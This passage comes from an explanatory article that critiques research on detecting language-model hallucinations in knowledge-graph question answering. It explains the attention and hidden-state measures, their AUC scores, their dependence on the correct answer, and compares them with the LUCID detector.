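The researchers' *Path Reliance Degree* measures *attention*, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token when it produces a new one. A model calculates attention many times in parallel, in units called heads, and does this in each of its layers. The measure averages over all of them:

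PRD = Σ ( *α*path − *α*other ) / ( *L* × *H* × *A* )

The sum covers *L* layers, *H* heads and *A* answer tokens. *α*path is the share of attention on the shortest path, meaning the triples that link the question's entity to the correct answer in the fewest steps. *α*other is the share on everything else. If 86 percent of attention is on the path and 14 percent is elsewhere, PRD is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72.

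Their other measure, the *Semantic Alignment Score*, compares the answer with the triples:

SAS = (1 / *T*) × Σ maxᵢ cos( **h**ₜ, **g**ᵢ )

Here **h**ₜ is the model's *hidden state* for answer token *t*, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. **g**ᵢ is the average hidden state when the same model reads triple *i*. The score is the average, over the *T* answer tokens, of each token's similarity to its most similar triple. If an answer has two tokens whose highest similarities are 0.5 and 0.3, its score is 0.4. The comparison uses the triples on the shortest path and some closely connected ones.

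Li and colleagues propose that models give wrong answers when their attention gets stuck on a shortcut, or when the answer's hidden states drift away from the triples and toward what the model memorized. They measured both in 5,000 of Llama's answers and split the answers at the median of each measure. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers in each group.

| | High similarity to the triples | Low similarity to the triples |
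|---|---|---|
| High attention to the path | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Low attention to the path | 5.0 | 22.2 |

Low similarity goes with more errors in both rows, but the effect of attention is inconsistent. High attention to the path goes with nearly twice as many errors when similarity is high, but half as many when it is low. The "high" and "low" attention groups also differ little in attention, with average PRDs of about 0.75 and 0.70. If the two shares of attention add up to 1, the model gave the path about 88 percent of its attention in the high group and 85 percent in the low group.

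### In a one-hop question, the shortest path is the answer

A more basic problem with the shortcut explanation is that one-hop questions have no intermediate steps to skip. A single triple connects the film to the answer. If the question is when *Conspiracy* came out, the shortest path is (Conspiracy, release_year, 2001), the exact fact the model needs. If a question has several correct answers, the path contains a triple for each.

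High attention to this "path" therefore can't mean that the model took a shortcut around the real reasoning. If anything, it should help, as it seems to for the answers with low similarity. Over all the answers, wrong ones had slightly higher path attention, by 0.18 standard deviations. Questions with several answers might explain this difference, because they put more triples on the path, which could attract more attention, and give the model more chances to make a mistake. Comparing questions with the same number of answers would test this explanation. The shortcut idea needs a test on multi-hop questions, where a model can reach an answer without following the chain.

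The software also needs the correct answer to find the shortest path. This also affects the similarity measure, which compares the model's output with triples chosen partly for their connection to that answer. If the model correctly answers "2001", its hidden states will probably resemble those of a triple that contains "2001". A low score may therefore just mean that the answer is wrong, not that drifting away from the triples caused the error.

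For the same reason, a working system couldn't calculate either measure as the paper defines it. The researchers write that their detector requires no labeled answers, but its two main inputs depend on them. A developer could instead use the path from the question's entity to whatever answer the model gave. That would check whether the graph connects the two, but the graph can also connect the entity to a wrong answer. If the model gave the film's director instead of its release year, the software would still find a path from the film to the director.

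The two measures don't detect errors very well, even with the correct answer available. The table shows the *AUC*, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| What the detector uses | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the path | 0.550 | 0.507 |
| Similarity to the triples | 0.632 | 0.633 |
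| Both | 0.657 | 0.673 |
| Both, plus surface features | 0.833 | 0.851 |

Most of the detector's success depends on surface features unrelated to the graph, including the answer's length, repeated words and the number of commas. The models had to answer with lists, so commas and length may indicate how many answers they gave or whether they followed the format. The researchers didn't test the surface features alone, so it's unclear how much the internal measures contribute to the final score. With Llama, the full detector caught 52 percent of the wrong answers, and 56 percent of the answers it flagged were wrong. It beat six other methods, but according to the paper's appendix, those methods didn't use the correct answer.

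### A detector that doesn't need the correct answer

Zhu and colleagues' detector, LUCID, avoids this problem by using the whole retrieved subgraph. It records how much attention the model gave to each node and edge, and how similar each relation is to the question. A graph neural network then estimates the chance of a hallucination. The network learned from labeled answers to other questions, but it doesn't need the correct answer to check a new response.

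LUCID's AUC was between 0.72 and 0.81 across three systems and three question sets, which is useful but far from reliable. On some sets, it was only about as good as a method without a graph. For example, on QALD-10 questions with a system called StructGPT, LUCID scored 0.812. SelfCheckGPT, which asks the model the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree, scored 0.813.

Attention was LUCID's most important input. Replacing it with scores from hidden states worked barely better than using random numbers. In contrast, attention was the weaker of the two measures that Li and colleagues tested. The results may differ because LUCID keeps a separate attention value for each layer and head, while PRD averages them all into a single number and may lose the useful part. The two studies also used different questions and definitions of hallucination. Because their results disagree,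 neither study shows where in the model the errors start.

A detector can be useful even if it doesn't explain the errors it finds. Zhu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer every question and sent only the responses that LUCID flagged to Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. With one graph system on GrailQA, this raised exact match from 69.2 to 76.3 percent. Using the larger model for every question scored 77.0 percent but cost $31, compared with $11 for sending it only the flagged responses.
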